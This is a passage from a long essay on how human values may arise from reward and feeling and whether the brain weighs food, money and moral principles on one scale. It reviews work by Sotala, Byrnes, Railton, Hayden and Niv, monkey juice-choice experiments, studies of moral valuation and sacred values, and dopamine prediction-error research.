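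Carruthers also reports growing support for the idea that valence is the common scale on which humans and other animals compare options when they decide intuitively. This supports Sotala's view only for intuitive decisions, and people often make decisions about their values by working through arguments.

Affect probably doesn't account for all learned value, because people can want things without liking them. Sotala still focuses on liking, because the values that matter most to us seem to him to involve it, whereas wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion. He calls this a "preliminary conjecture", and it is a judgement about which motives deserve to count as values, not a finding about the brain. It also fits some values poorly. For example, a man may value nursing his dying father yet dislike nearly every hour of it, though Sotala could reply that the thought of leaving his father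 alone feels much worse.

### From a first taste to a plan

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he places large-scale learning in areas such as the cortex and evolved reflexes in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem.

The cortex builds a model of the world mostly by predicting sensory input. It can check each prediction against the input that follows, so the model can grow without reward. Byrnes thinks people form most concepts this way and that reward then marks some of them as good. In Sotala's view, rewards also help determine which concepts people form.

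Byrnes gives the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake that he first ate two years before the events he describes. If asked beforehand, he would have said he expected it to be delicious, but the circuits that prepare the body for food had predicted only something mildly pleasant. When he took a bite, signals from his taste buds went to both the cortex and the medulla, in the brainstem. Innate circuits in the medulla responded to the taste and his bodily state with saliva, hormones and other reactions. This response was stronger than predicted, so the steering subsystem sent corrections to the predictors. They now respond more strongly whenever the concept of eating prinsesstårta becomes active. He calls this step credit assignment.

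One of these predictors forecasts what Byrnes calls valence, a signal that strengthens the current thought when positive and discards it when negative. Valence in this sense is closer to wanting than to the pleasantness Sotala has in mind.

After a person's first bite of the cake, even an idle thought of it has some positive valence. A possible plan for getting a slice has more, a firm decision has more still, and a forkful on its way to the mouth has the most. Byrnes attributes this to the thoughts becoming steadily more "real". Since early childhood, idle thoughts of a thing have often come just before plans to get it, and the most real thoughts just before the thing itself, so the predictors have learned to assign higher valence to more real thoughts. Valence rises when the person moves from a daydream to a plan, which keeps the plan in mind, and falls if they drift back, so they eventually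 act on the plan and phone the bakery.

In an earlier version of this step, a thought was more real the more strongly it activated the concept of eating the cake. A reader objected that a vivid daydream activates that concept far more than the thought of looking for a cash machine to get money for the cake's eggs and milk, though the second thought is more likely to lead to eating the cake. Byrnes revised the account in January 2026. He still thinks strength of activation is part of the answer, but he no longer commits to a view of what separates plans from daydreams in the brain. People can plainly tell the two apart, so some signal must distinguish them, but the account does not fully explain how wanting becomes planning.

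Byrnes's earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains why people would come to want cake rather than the reward signal. He imagines a simple-minded editor that adjusts desires to match rewards. If someone's desire for a thing has strength 10 and the thing brings a reward of −5, the editor weakens the desire for whatever the person was thinking about. A child soon learns that sweets predict a certain reward. As an adult she may read that neural signals predict it too, but the thought of sweets already predicts it fully, so no prediction error remains to make her want the signals. On this account, the homunculus that troubled Butlin is only a mechanism for updating desires, and the person still wants things in the world.

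Byrnes chose cake as his example because it is an easy case. He says nobody knows which innate circuits lie behind his occasional urge to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. The circuits behind a value such as honesty are at least as poorly understood.

### How moral values might join knowledge to feeling

In *The neural basis of human moral cognition* (2005), Moll, Zahn and colleagues propose that moral emotions and moral values arise when the brain combines three components. The prefrontal cortex stores knowledge of how events usually unfold, such as the stages of a dinner party. The temporal lobes store social cues, like a sad expression, and social concepts, like helplessness. Deeper structures, including the hypothalamus, produce motivational states such as attachment, aggression and anxiety, which are not by themselves directed at anything.

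The main example is compassion for an orphaned girl. An observer sees her sad face, understands that she is helpless, and knows that her parents died in an accident and that few families adopt children her age. What the observer sees and knows combines with sadness, anxiety and attachment to produce a single experience. Anxiety alone would not be about the girl, and an observer with only the knowledge could describe her situation accurately but have no urge to help.

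Moll and colleagues reject the common view that reason competes with emotion and holds it in check. They predict that damage to the anterior temporal lobe will impair a person's understanding of "honour" or "greed" but not of how to shop at a supermarket. Damage around the hypothalamus should distort what motivates the person but leave their knowledge of the rules intact.

Imaging studies have found activity in these regions during compassion, guilt, embarrassment and indignation, but that doesn't show that the brain binds the ingredients together as the model requires. There is less evidence on values than on emotions. Moll and colleagues give being an honest citizen and being a caring parent as examples of moral values, and acknowledge that the basis of such values in the brain is poorly understood.

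The model also explains little about how a particular concept acquires its feeling. Sotala thinks culture is part of the answer, and borrows an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In Orissa, India, foreigners and dogs may go near a temple's entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Haidt suggests that children who grow up with such rules later find ideas like sacredness self-evident. Sotala adds that the children need concepts that connect each level of purity with the right behaviour, and that new ideas with the same structure then come easily. This plausibly explains why sacredness makes sense to them, but they could understand it without caring about it.

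### Desires that learn

If past reward attaches feeling to a concept, later experience should be able to change that feeling. The philosopher Peter Railton treats such change as part of desire itself in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017). On his account, a desire begins with a favourable feeling about some prospect, which produces an expectation that the prospect will be satisfying and a motivation to bring it about. The feeling then grows or fades depending on whether experience meets the expectation.

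Railton describes a lawyer who works for years to become a partner in a leading New York firm. She succeeds early and finds that she doesn't want the life after all. The traditional explanation is that only her beliefs have changed, because she always wanted a satisfying life but was wrong about how to get one.

Railton replies that correcting a belief often fails to correct the desire. He takes the point from Hume, who observed that people can be fully convinced that a distant good is greater than a near one and still choose the near one. Their belief is accurate, so the mistake must be in how strongly they want each thing. If so, desire itself has something to learn.

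*Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post about an earlier version of Railton's theory, raises a doubt about its scope. Someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because it might taste new and pleasant seems to want the fruit only as a means to the taste. Perhaps whenever a desire changes through learning in the way Railton describes, its object is wanted only as a means to what the person expects from it. That seems right about the fruit but not about friendship, because an expectation can regulate a desire without being its real object. A man may expect his friendship with a colleague to go well, and care less about the colleague after the colleague is repeatedly cold to him, without ever having wanted the friendship as a means to pleasant evenings.

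Railton recognises a more serious limit for personal values. His cases mostly concern things people can try for themselves. He thinks experience can also change more abstract desires, as long as the person can detect, even indirectly, a gap between what they imagined and what happened. Someone who campaigns for fair trials in a distant country may never be able to detect such a gap.

### Values that come from an argument

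A man who has always enjoyed meat reads an argument about the suffering of animals on factory farms and gives up meat the same week. Avoiding meat has never brought him any reward. If a value must abstract over situations that were rewarding in the past, he can't yet value avoiding meat.

The natural reply is that the argument redirected a feeling he already had. He hated cruelty, and now he believes that factory farming is cruel. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends the principle that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from an existing one. Some rationalists, described in PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, hold instead that believing one is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam can directly produce a desire to give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers go further and hold that a judgement about what is good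 or obligatory can lead to action independently of any earlier desire.

This is hard to settle by observation, because a follower of Hume can always suppose that the donor already wanted to do the right thing. That is reasonable if there is separate evidence for it. For example, if the former meat eater used to get angry when he saw someone kick a dog, he hated cruelty before he heard the argument. But if the only evidence for the earlier desire is that he changed his mind, the principle explains very little.

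People can also acquire a desire from others without being given reasons for it. Railton points to advertisements that show a luxury watch beside attractive, confident people, making viewers want a watch they have never owned and may not need. Propaganda can similarly turn groups against each other despite their experience of living together in peace for years. In these cases the feeling comes from an image, and the person finds out only later, if at all, whether it was justified.

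Byrnes also replies that thinking alone can trigger a reward signal. A vivid thought of a frightened calf might immediately activate innate social circuits, so the argument could produce the negative signal without a visit to a farm. But he also says that the circuits behind altruism and other social instincts have yet to be worked out, so this reply remains a hypothesis.

These additions let the view explain most values that come from arguments, but they also make it much less definite. "Past reward" now covers rewards from other things and from thoughts, and it is hard to name a value that could not have come from one of those. Sotala concedes that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also would not have predicted a finding he mentions, that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements, such as accepting harm to one person to save several.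 This finding suggests that reasoning contributes something to moral judgement that his account leaves out.

### Desires that are not values

Sotala allows any concept to be a value, even an unconscious one. The after-dinner cigarette fits his definition well, even though smoking is not one of the smoker's personal values. The smoker has a concept of the cigarette that covers many rewarding evenings, and the thought of it is pleasant.

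Byrnes made this objection to a similar definition, that values are roughly what the brain takes to be the deeper sources of its rewards. He described someone who lies in bed after the alarm, about to miss a train and have to walk to work in the rain. This person would say that staying in bed doesn't fit their values, but they want to stay there, since they are doing it. Byrnes concluded that the definition describes desires rather than values. A defender of the definition replied that desires tend to be short-sighted while values go deeper. Byrnes pointed out that someone can want for years to be a father one day, and that this is still a desire.

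He suggests that people value something when they find both the thing itself and the idea of themselves doing it motivating. The pillow meets only the first condition. The smoker enjoys the cigarette but not the thought of being a smoker. The suggestion also covers the former believer who is disgusted by a ham sandwich but would probably be glad to be someone who could eat it.

Sotala similarly suggests that an addict's wish to quit might consist of bad feelings attached to the concept of being a drug user, or good feelings attached to the concept of quitting. He admits that this doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. It also doesn't explain why the feeling about being a drug user should count as the addict's value any more than the feeling about the drug.

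Byrnes's test gives that feeling a special role, but it counts too many things as values. A teenager may enjoy smoking and also enjoy picturing himself as a smoker, because he thinks it makes him look older. He passes both tests, but he might still deny that smoking is one of his values. A person can like how he looks in a role without judging it worthwhile, so passing the test doesn't show that he endorses the role.

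Byrnes also observes, more usefully, that someone with an itchy nose would be just as happy for the itch to disappear as to scratch it, while someone who wants children would not accept losing that wish as a solution. The smoker would probably welcome a pill that ended the craving but refuse one that ended all concern for health. People tend to protect their values in this way, but generally not their urges. They may also protect a grudge, so this protectiveness is a sign of a value but does not define one.

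### Where a value came from and what it is

Sotala describes values in two ways that are not quite equivalent. One description is that values are concepts that abstract over past rewards, which makes a person's history part of the definition. The other is that they are mental representations whose attached feelings encode the value the brain has learned, which concerns only the person's present state.

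Suppose one woman came to value honesty because her parents praised her for it, and another because a philosophy course convinced her. They now feel the same about lying, notice the same temptations and make the same sacrifices to avoid it. If Sotala includes past reward in his definition of a value, he may have to say that only the first woman values honesty, which is implausible. If he leaves it out, reward explains how people usually acquire values but is no longer part of what a value is. A value is then just a concept with feeling attached, which a theorist who thinks values are feelings could accept.

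Byrnes acknowledges a similar limit in *Valence & Normativity* (2023). He calls valence the substance from which all desires, preferences and values are built, but adds that understanding valence would not mean understanding everything about them. The pillow and the wish for children both have positive valence, but the person in bed can tell which one is a value.

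## Whether the brain measures food, money and principles on one scale

Someone who finds a wallet has to weigh money against honesty. The brain may do this by converting both into the same neural quantity it uses to compare chocolate with salad. Honesty would then influence the choice as any other reward does, which would support Schroeder and others who base values on reward. If the brain instead handles principles separately, that would count against them and fit better with Watson's early view that judging something good differs from having an appetite for it.

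Neither result would be conclusive. Even if the brain uses a common scale, a judgement might determine where honesty falls on it. And separate regions could work out what honesty requires and what the money is worth before the brain compares the two.

### How choices between juices reveal a value

The most direct evidence for a common scale comes from monkeys. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had monkeys choose between juices offered in different amounts. The researchers inferred the relative value of the juices from these choices, then used it to interpret the firing of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC).

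Suppose a monkey prefers grape juice to apple juice, and an experimenter always offers it a choice between one drop of grape and a varying amount of apple.

| Drops of apple juice offered | How often the monkey takes the apple juice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 6 | 100% |

The monkey has no preference between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, so a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple. Two drops of grape are then worth six drops of apple, so the monkey should usually take them over five drops of apple but not over seven.

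Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of cells in the OFC. "Offer value" cells fire according to the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen juice" cells according to which juice the monkey picks, and "chosen value" cells according to how much the picked juice is worth. The chosen value cells matter most for the common scale because, in this example, they should fire equally whether the monkey takes one drop of grape or three of apple, although the two differ in taste and volume. Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers researchers find neurons that encode the value of different goods* (2006) describes the result as evidence of a common scale for goods that otherwise have no shared measure.

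A useful scale also has to produce consistent rankings. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and so should prefer lobster to salmon. This property, called transitivity, is easy to guarantee if steak has the same value whatever else is on the menu. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that some OFC cells respond to a good the same way whichever alternative is offered with it.

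The value of a good should also fall as an animal gets tired of it. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, gave monkeys choices between bundles that each contained two rewards. As the monkeys consumed them, some rewards lost their appeal faster than others, and the responses of OFC cells followed these changes. The rewards stayed the same, so the cells were not just identifying them.

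In people, researchers mostly rely on imaging. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) reflects how much people will pay for foods in an auction. Oscar Bartra and colleagues' large 2013 meta-analysis of imaging studies is a standard citation for the link between this region and value. Other studies have extended the idea to money, beauty, praise and status. But each point in a brain scan averages over many cells, so one group of cells there could respond to food and another to praise. Overlap in a scan is therefore weaker evidence of a single scale than one cell that responds the same way to grape and apple juice.

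### The case against a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not use a single scale for most choices. They define "value" as a single number for an item's worth, which means the same thing for food, water or free time and doesn't depend on what else is available. This number corresponds to r in the prediction-error formula, the reward from one event, rather than V, the forecast of all future reward. They accept that the brain can work out such a number when it has to, but doubt that it usually does.

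Economists have mostly claimed only that people choose as if they were comparing values. Milton Friedman compared people to a billiards player who shoots as if he had mastered geometry but may not know any. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists turned this convenient description into a claim about the brain without enough evidence.

Hayden and Niv also question how well the description fits behaviour. In one old puzzle, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each prize is twice the one before and half as likely, so every outcome adds 50 cents to the average winnings, which are infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by saying that subjective value grows more slowly than the amount of money. Hayden and Niv reply that subjective value would have to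 level off so quickly that it would no longer predict people's other choices, and that simple rules of thumb better predict what people will pay to play.

People can make many choices using such rules, without a common scale. Someone looking for a flat might take the cheapest, or compare two flats on rent, size and location and choose the one that is better on more of these. In laboratory studies, people who can decide what information to see tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next. We would not expect this if they added up the value of each option first.

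A bee swarm can choose a nest site without any bee calculating what the site is worth. Sites differ in about twenty ways, including size, wind and safety from predators, but a scout typically checks only three or four of these, and checks them badly. If the site seems good enough, she signals its quality to other bees, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. The signals correlate loosely with a site's overall quality, so an observer might wrongly conclude that they encode it. Hayden and Niv suspect that some "value signals" in the brain also correlate with value without encoding it.

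Their most basic objection is that nobody can measure value separately from choice. Choices also reflect habits, such as pressing the same button again, and experimenters can make people choose a snack more often just by drawing attention to it. If a cell's firing follows these changes, it may reflect preference rather than value. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where they differ, but they can't identify those cases without an independent measure of value. Value can still be a meaningful concept, since scientists often infer quantities they can't observe directly, but a close match between firing and choice isn't enough to show that a cell represents value.

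Many other things vary with value. A better reward attracts more attention, causes more surprise and makes an animal move more vigorously. In an experiment with only three or four rewards, a cell that responds differently to them for some other reason may happen to fire most for the best and least for the worst. Most OFC cells show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises.

Some cells' firing also seems to depend on how a reward compares with the alternative. In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported that OFC cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This conflicts with Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's finding, and Hayden and Niv say that most later studies agree with Tremblay and Schultz. However, *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) offers an explanation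 consistent with a single scale. Offer value cells adjust their sensitivity to the range of values available, so the same juice can produce different firing in different sessions. Changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so a later stage of the decision must correct for the adjustment.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly which action to take. They describe a reinforcement-learning model with two parts, an "actor" that selects actions and a "critic" that estimates how good the overall situation is. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

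Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies to press them may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal gets as much juice as it can, but nothing in the actor indicates that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Volunteers learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. If the worse option in the rewarding pair pays £1 a quarter of the time, and the better option in the punishing pair costs £1 a quarter of the time, the first gains 25p on average and the second loses 25p. When volunteers had to choose between options like these, they tended to pick the one that lost money, because they had learned to choose it in its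 original pair and to avoid the other. A brain that stored values only relative to each pair could make the same mistake, but it wouldn't be using a common scale either.

This alternative may still be compatible with much of the reward view. The critic still has to add up different kinds of reward to compute its prediction errors, and Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement-learning models require a common scale in this sense. An animal might therefore learn from food, water and company on one scale without using that scale to choose between them. Schroeder bases desire on learning signals, so his theory needs a common scale only for learning.

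### Changing a choice with an electric current

If OFC cells only reflected choices made elsewhere, changing their activity should not systematically affect what an animal chooses. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, tested this by passing a weak current through the OFC of rhesus monkeys. This was difficult because cells for different juices are mixed together, so a current excites both groups.

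The researchers got around this by using the cells' adjustment to the range of values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the value of the grape juice varies between 0 and 10 during a session, while the value of the apple juice varies between 0 and 4. Each group of cells fires 20 more spikes a second at the top of its range than at the bottom, so one extra spike a second represents 0.5 units of value for grape but only 0.2 for apple. If the current adds 4 spikes a second to both groups, the grape juice gains 2 units and the apple juice gains 0.8. The monkey should then choose grape more often.

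The monkeys' choices did shift towards the juice with the wider range. When the researchers instead applied a stronger current during one of two successive offers, it disrupted the monkeys' evaluation of that offer and their comparison of the two, and their choices became more erratic.

This is a good reply to the claim that value signals merely accompany a choice. It also partly answers the worry about attention and effort, since a general increase in either would not obviously favour the juice with the wider range. It doesn't rule out a code for relative preference that adjusts to the range in the same way. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test: a new combination of two offers of 0.05 ml should produce about the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried it when they wrote.

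Another doubt remained because the strong current could have affected nerve fibres that pass near the OFC on their way to other regions. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) later found in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without changing the values of the offers. This makes it more likely that the OFC helps compare values as well as represent them.

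Results from rodents have been less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the OFC in rats, and the rats' choices between goods didn't change. The group had already found the same for the outer part. The inactivation clearly worked, because it disrupted another task in the same animals. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off an outer part of the OFC made mice choose erratically between juices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, by Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), also reports that rats needed part of the OFC and a connected part of the striatum for such choices. The results may conflict because the groups used different tasks or switched off different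 areas.

Padoa-Schioppa draws a much broader conclusion from the monkey experiments than they support. WashU Medicine quotes him as saying that the same circuit underlies choices between dishes, investments and election candidates, and probably decisions about careers and marriage. But two juices relieve the same thirst, so they are much easier to compare than money and honesty. A monkey that trades one drop of grape juice for three of apple shows that a common scale is possible, but not that the scale includes principles.

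### Giving money away

People deciding whether to give money to charity must trade a moral aim against a material one. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021) summarise imaging studies of such choices in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*. Activity in the vmPFC mostly followed the combined value of the options, and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) influenced this activity. The TPJ, which lies above and behind the ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, is often active when people think about what others believe or intend.

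In one such study, the right TPJ was most active when a donation cost exactly as much as the person was willing to pay, the point where self-interest and concern for others are most evenly balanced. Other researchers changed people's altruistic choices by applying magnetic pulses to the region. Both findings appear in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, by Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026).

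These results suggest that social considerations influence the same region that tracks the value of food and money, roughly as the common-scale hypothesis predicts. But as Ugazio and colleagues point out, every option in the donation studies also had a price. The vmPFC may have been tracking how much the money was worth to the person after moral concerns reduced its appeal, rather than the moral value itself.

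### Lives and francs

Ugazio and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that kept moral and financial choices apart, and scanned 25 students in Zurich while they made both. In the financial task, students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and a sum of 20 to 120 francs paid up to six months later. In the moral task, they imagined a patient in a coma whose organs could save between one and ten other people, and chose whether to end the patient's life support or let the others die. The patient's criminal record ranged from none to serial murder.

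The two tasks had the same mathematical structure:

value of waiting = francs / (1 + K × delay)

value of saving the group = lives / (1 + K × deservingness)

Each student rated delay and deservingness on scales from 0 to 100, and K is how strongly those ratings affect that student's choices in the task. If a student has a financial K of 0.01 and rates a delay at 50, receiving 60 francs after that delay is worth 40 francs today, so waiting is worth more to that student than 20 francs today. For a student with a moral K of 0.1, saving ten people has a value of 5 if the patient scores 10 for deservingness and 1 if the patient scores 90.

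These formulas fitted the students' choices well in both tasks. In the task about lives, the students made graded trade-offs between the number of people they could save and who would have to die. However, those who heavily discounted delayed money were no more likely to discount lives heavily (the correlation was −0.05). If one general tendency governed both kinds of valuation, we would expect the two kinds of discounting to be correlated.

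In the scans, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of the delayed money. Activity in the right TPJ and two other regions rose with the moral value of not harming the patient, significantly more than it did with financial value. No region's activity correlated significantly with both the value of the money and the value of saving the group.

The separation between moral and financial value was not clean. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and part of the parietal lobe rose with the value of saving the group, but the difference from the financial task was not significant there. Ugazio and colleagues conclude that moral valuation is partly specialised and partly shared with financial choice. They place the financial signal in the vmPFC, but the peak they list is much higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. A separate test gave clearer support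 for a separate financial signal. In areas that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to financial value, activity tracked the value of the money but not the value of saving lives.

The sample was small, and the tasks differed in more than morality. One concerned strangers in a hospital and the other the student's own income, so a choice about strangers with no moral stakes might also have produced more activity in the TPJ. Ugazio and colleagues accept that they can't tell which difference was responsible. They suggest that the brain computes moral values in separate regions and combines them with financial ones in the vmPFC only when it has to trade them off. If so, both sides are partly right, since the brain would value principles separately but could still compare them with money on a shared scale.

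### Judging which act is worse

Zhu and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the study of lives and francs, used a task that didn't involve money. They scanned 53 students while they looked at pairs of pictures of scenes such as robbery, domestic abuse or a sports match. On half of the 320 trials, the students picked the picture with the more serious moral violation. On the other half, they picked the one that covered more of a grey background. The two tasks used the same pictures and buttons and differed only in the question.

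The students had rated all the pictures beforehand, which let the researchers measure how hard each choice was. They defined conflict as 100% minus the difference between the two pictures' ratings. If a student rated one picture at 60% and the other at 32%, the conflict was 72%. If the second picture was rated at 56% instead, the conflict was 96%.

One model of decision-making fitted both tasks. In this model, evidence for an answer builds up at a rate proportional to the difference between the ratings until it reaches a threshold. For the two pairs above, the differences are 28 and 4 points, so evidence builds up seven times as fast for the first pair. Students who built up evidence efficiently in one task also tended to do so in the other (the correlation was 0.45).

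Despite this similarity, no brain region responded significantly to conflict in both tasks. As moral choices got harder, activity rose in the back part of the right TPJ and in two regions of the frontal lobes. As choices about size got harder, activity rose in visual areas and fell in the front part of the right TPJ. Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that moral choices use the same neural machinery as other choices. They think it supports the "social brain hypothesis", which holds that evolution shaped specialised circuits for life in groups.

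The result bears only indirectly on reward, because the comparison was with judging size. Food, money and honesty could share a scale without patches of grey being on it too. There is also evidence that perceptual and value-based choices depend on different brain regions. *Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus* reports that using magnetic pulses to reduce activity in part of the frontal lobe changed people's perceptual choices but not their value-based ones. Even if moral choices use the same system as choices between foods, we would expect them to look different from choices about size.

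Zhu and colleagues found no robust involvement of the vmPFC or the striatum in the moral task. Activity in these regions also didn't follow the severity of the violation in the chosen picture. But the students were identifying the worse act, not choosing something they wanted. A person can judge that robbery is worse than cheating at cards without being tempted by either. The study is therefore good evidence that people can make moral comparisons without much activity in the usual value regions, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a principle competes with something they want.

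### Values that people refuse to sell

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, studied that competition by offering people money to disown their values. The participants were 43 adults, 32 of whom were in a scanner for the first part of the experiment. They read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", and then chose between each statement and its opposite, 62 pairs in all. They learned only afterwards that they could sell their answers. Anyone who sold one had to sign a document stating the opposite.

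For each answer, participants could name a price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. They then rolled dice for a number up to 100. If the number was higher than their price, they sold the answer for that many dollars. This gave them a reason to be honest, because their price affected only whether they sold and not how much they got. Someone who would accept $30 gains nothing by asking for $60, and would miss a $45 sale if they rolled 45.

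On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale, though individuals ranged from 8% to 100%. Berns and colleagues call the values that people refused to sell "sacred". When participants repeated their choices 6 to 14 months later, 96% of these answers were the same. When asked for their reasons, they said they had thought about right and wrong for 73% of the sacred values, compared with 28% of the others.

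Participants were scanned in the first phase, while they read the statements and knew nothing about the sale. The left TPJ and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, were more active for statements about values that people later refused to sell. The OFC showed no significant difference (p = 0.42). Berns and colleagues reason that if sacred values were just very large amounts of ordinary value, they should have produced the most activity in regions such as the vmPFC and striatum. Because earlier studies had linked the ventrolateral region to remembering rules, Berns and colleagues conclude that people treat sacred values as rules about right and wrong and don't weigh their costs and benefits.

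This is the most direct evidence against placing principles on the same scale as money, but the conclusion is too strong. Failing to find a difference in the OFC doesn't show that there was none. The ventrolateral region also does more than retrieve rules, so activity there doesn't by itself show that a participant was thinking of one. The researchers did check that the result wasn't just due to laws against some of the acts, or to the length or wording of the statements.

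A later study, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* (2019), found a different pattern in supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, who rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They gave higher ratings for sacred values (6.6 out of 7, against 3.8 for other values) and answered faster, but several frontal and parietal regions were less active. One of these, the inferior frontal gyrus, overlaps with the ventrolateral region that was more active in the earlier study. The tasks were very different, so neither result refutes the other, but together they make it harder to claim that the brain has a characteristic response to sacred values. The faster answers could mean that people aren't weighing anything, or that the choice is so one-sided that weighing takes very little time.

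The money in the auction was also worth less than it appeared. Berns and colleagues paid participants the average over all their answers, counting unsold answers as $0. With 62 answers, selling one more for $50 would have added about 80 cents to the payment. A person might well refuse to sign away a belief in God for 80 cents but accept a larger sum. However, the instructions told participants to think of each answer as worth between $1 and $100. The number of bids also fell towards the upper limit, so the researchers thought a higher limit would have changed little.

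An auction can't distinguish a value that someone would give up only for a very high price from one they wouldn't give up at any price. Economists call the second kind of preference "lexicographic", because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. A word that begins with A comes before one that begins with B whatever the later letters are, and someone with a lexicographic preference for honesty would consider money only when the options were equally honest. Their choices could still be consistent, but no amount of money would be worth the same to them as avoiding a lie. The method that gives grape juice a value of three drops of apple depends on finding a point at which the monkey has no preference, and there is no such point for a principle that someone won't trade at any price.

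## What dopamine signals

People who won't give up their honesty for any amount of money must at some point have come to care about it. According to the reward theories, they learned to care through signals in the brain, the best known of which is dopamine. Schroeder's theory bases desire on a signal that drives learning. This is more careful than popular writing, which often treats dopamine as a measure of how good something is, so that valuing a thing would just mean getting a burst of dopamine from it. If the burst only corrects a forecast, it can at most help to produce a value, whereas a burst that measured how good something is could itself be one.

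### Expected and unexpected juice

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys as the animals learned that a flash of light came before a bit of apple or juice. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes the results, published in 1997. At first the neurons did not react to the light but fired faster when the juice arrived. After training, they fired faster at the light instead, and their firing dropped if no juice followed. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) adds that the trained neurons no longer responded to the expected juice, and that the drop took them below their normal rate.

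The prediction-error formula gives the same pattern. Once the light has gained the full value of the juice, the expected juice causes no error. The light causes a positive error because the monkey can't foresee it, and missing juice causes a negative error.

A trained monkey still wants juice that its dopamine neurons barely respond to, which is evidence against treating the dopamine burst as the juice's value. Similarly, a man may value his wife's company above everything else even though nothing about it surprises him after thirty years. If the burst were the value, he would value her company only when it was better than usual.

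Error and value are easy to confuse because an unexpected cue, like the light here, causes an error as large as its whole learned value. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay defending the prediction-error account, describes a 2020 experiment that separates the two. Mice moved through a virtual-reality scene towards a reward, and the researchers sometimes teleported them forwards or backwards. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose briefly after a jump forwards and fell briefly after a jump backwards. A pure value signal would have moved to a new level and stayed there. Leaving out a reward that was 90% likely also causes a larger dip than leaving out one that was 10% likely, which fits the formula's errors of −0.9 and −0.1.

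Newer work suggests how the brain could do the subtraction. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard used light to stimulate a type of cell in the striatum whose activity grows as mice learn that an odour predicts reward. The dopamine neurons responded with a burst, followed by inhibition. Because the inhibition comes slightly later, it in effect subtracts the value of a moment ago from the value now. Untrained mice showed the same response, so the circuit seems able to calculate errors before the animal has learned anything. But the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. The circuit therefore doesn't explain why a monkey values juice or a person values honesty.

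### Looking back for a cause

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose instead that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn what caused it. In the standard account, an animal learns by looking forward from a cue and estimating how often a reward follows, whereas in theirs it waits for a reward and then looks back at what came before. Looking back could save effort, because there are many more cues than rewards.

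Suppose a mouse spends 100 short periods in a box. A bell rings in 10 of them, and sugar arrives in 8, always just after the bell. Looking back from the sugar, the mouse finds that the bell came first every time, although it rings in only 10% of periods. The bell therefore precedes sugar far more often than chance would predict, and is a good candidate for its cause. To know what to expect at the next bell, the mouse can turn this around with Bayes' rule:

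P(sugar after bell) = P(bell before sugar) × P(sugar) / P(bell) = 1 × 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8

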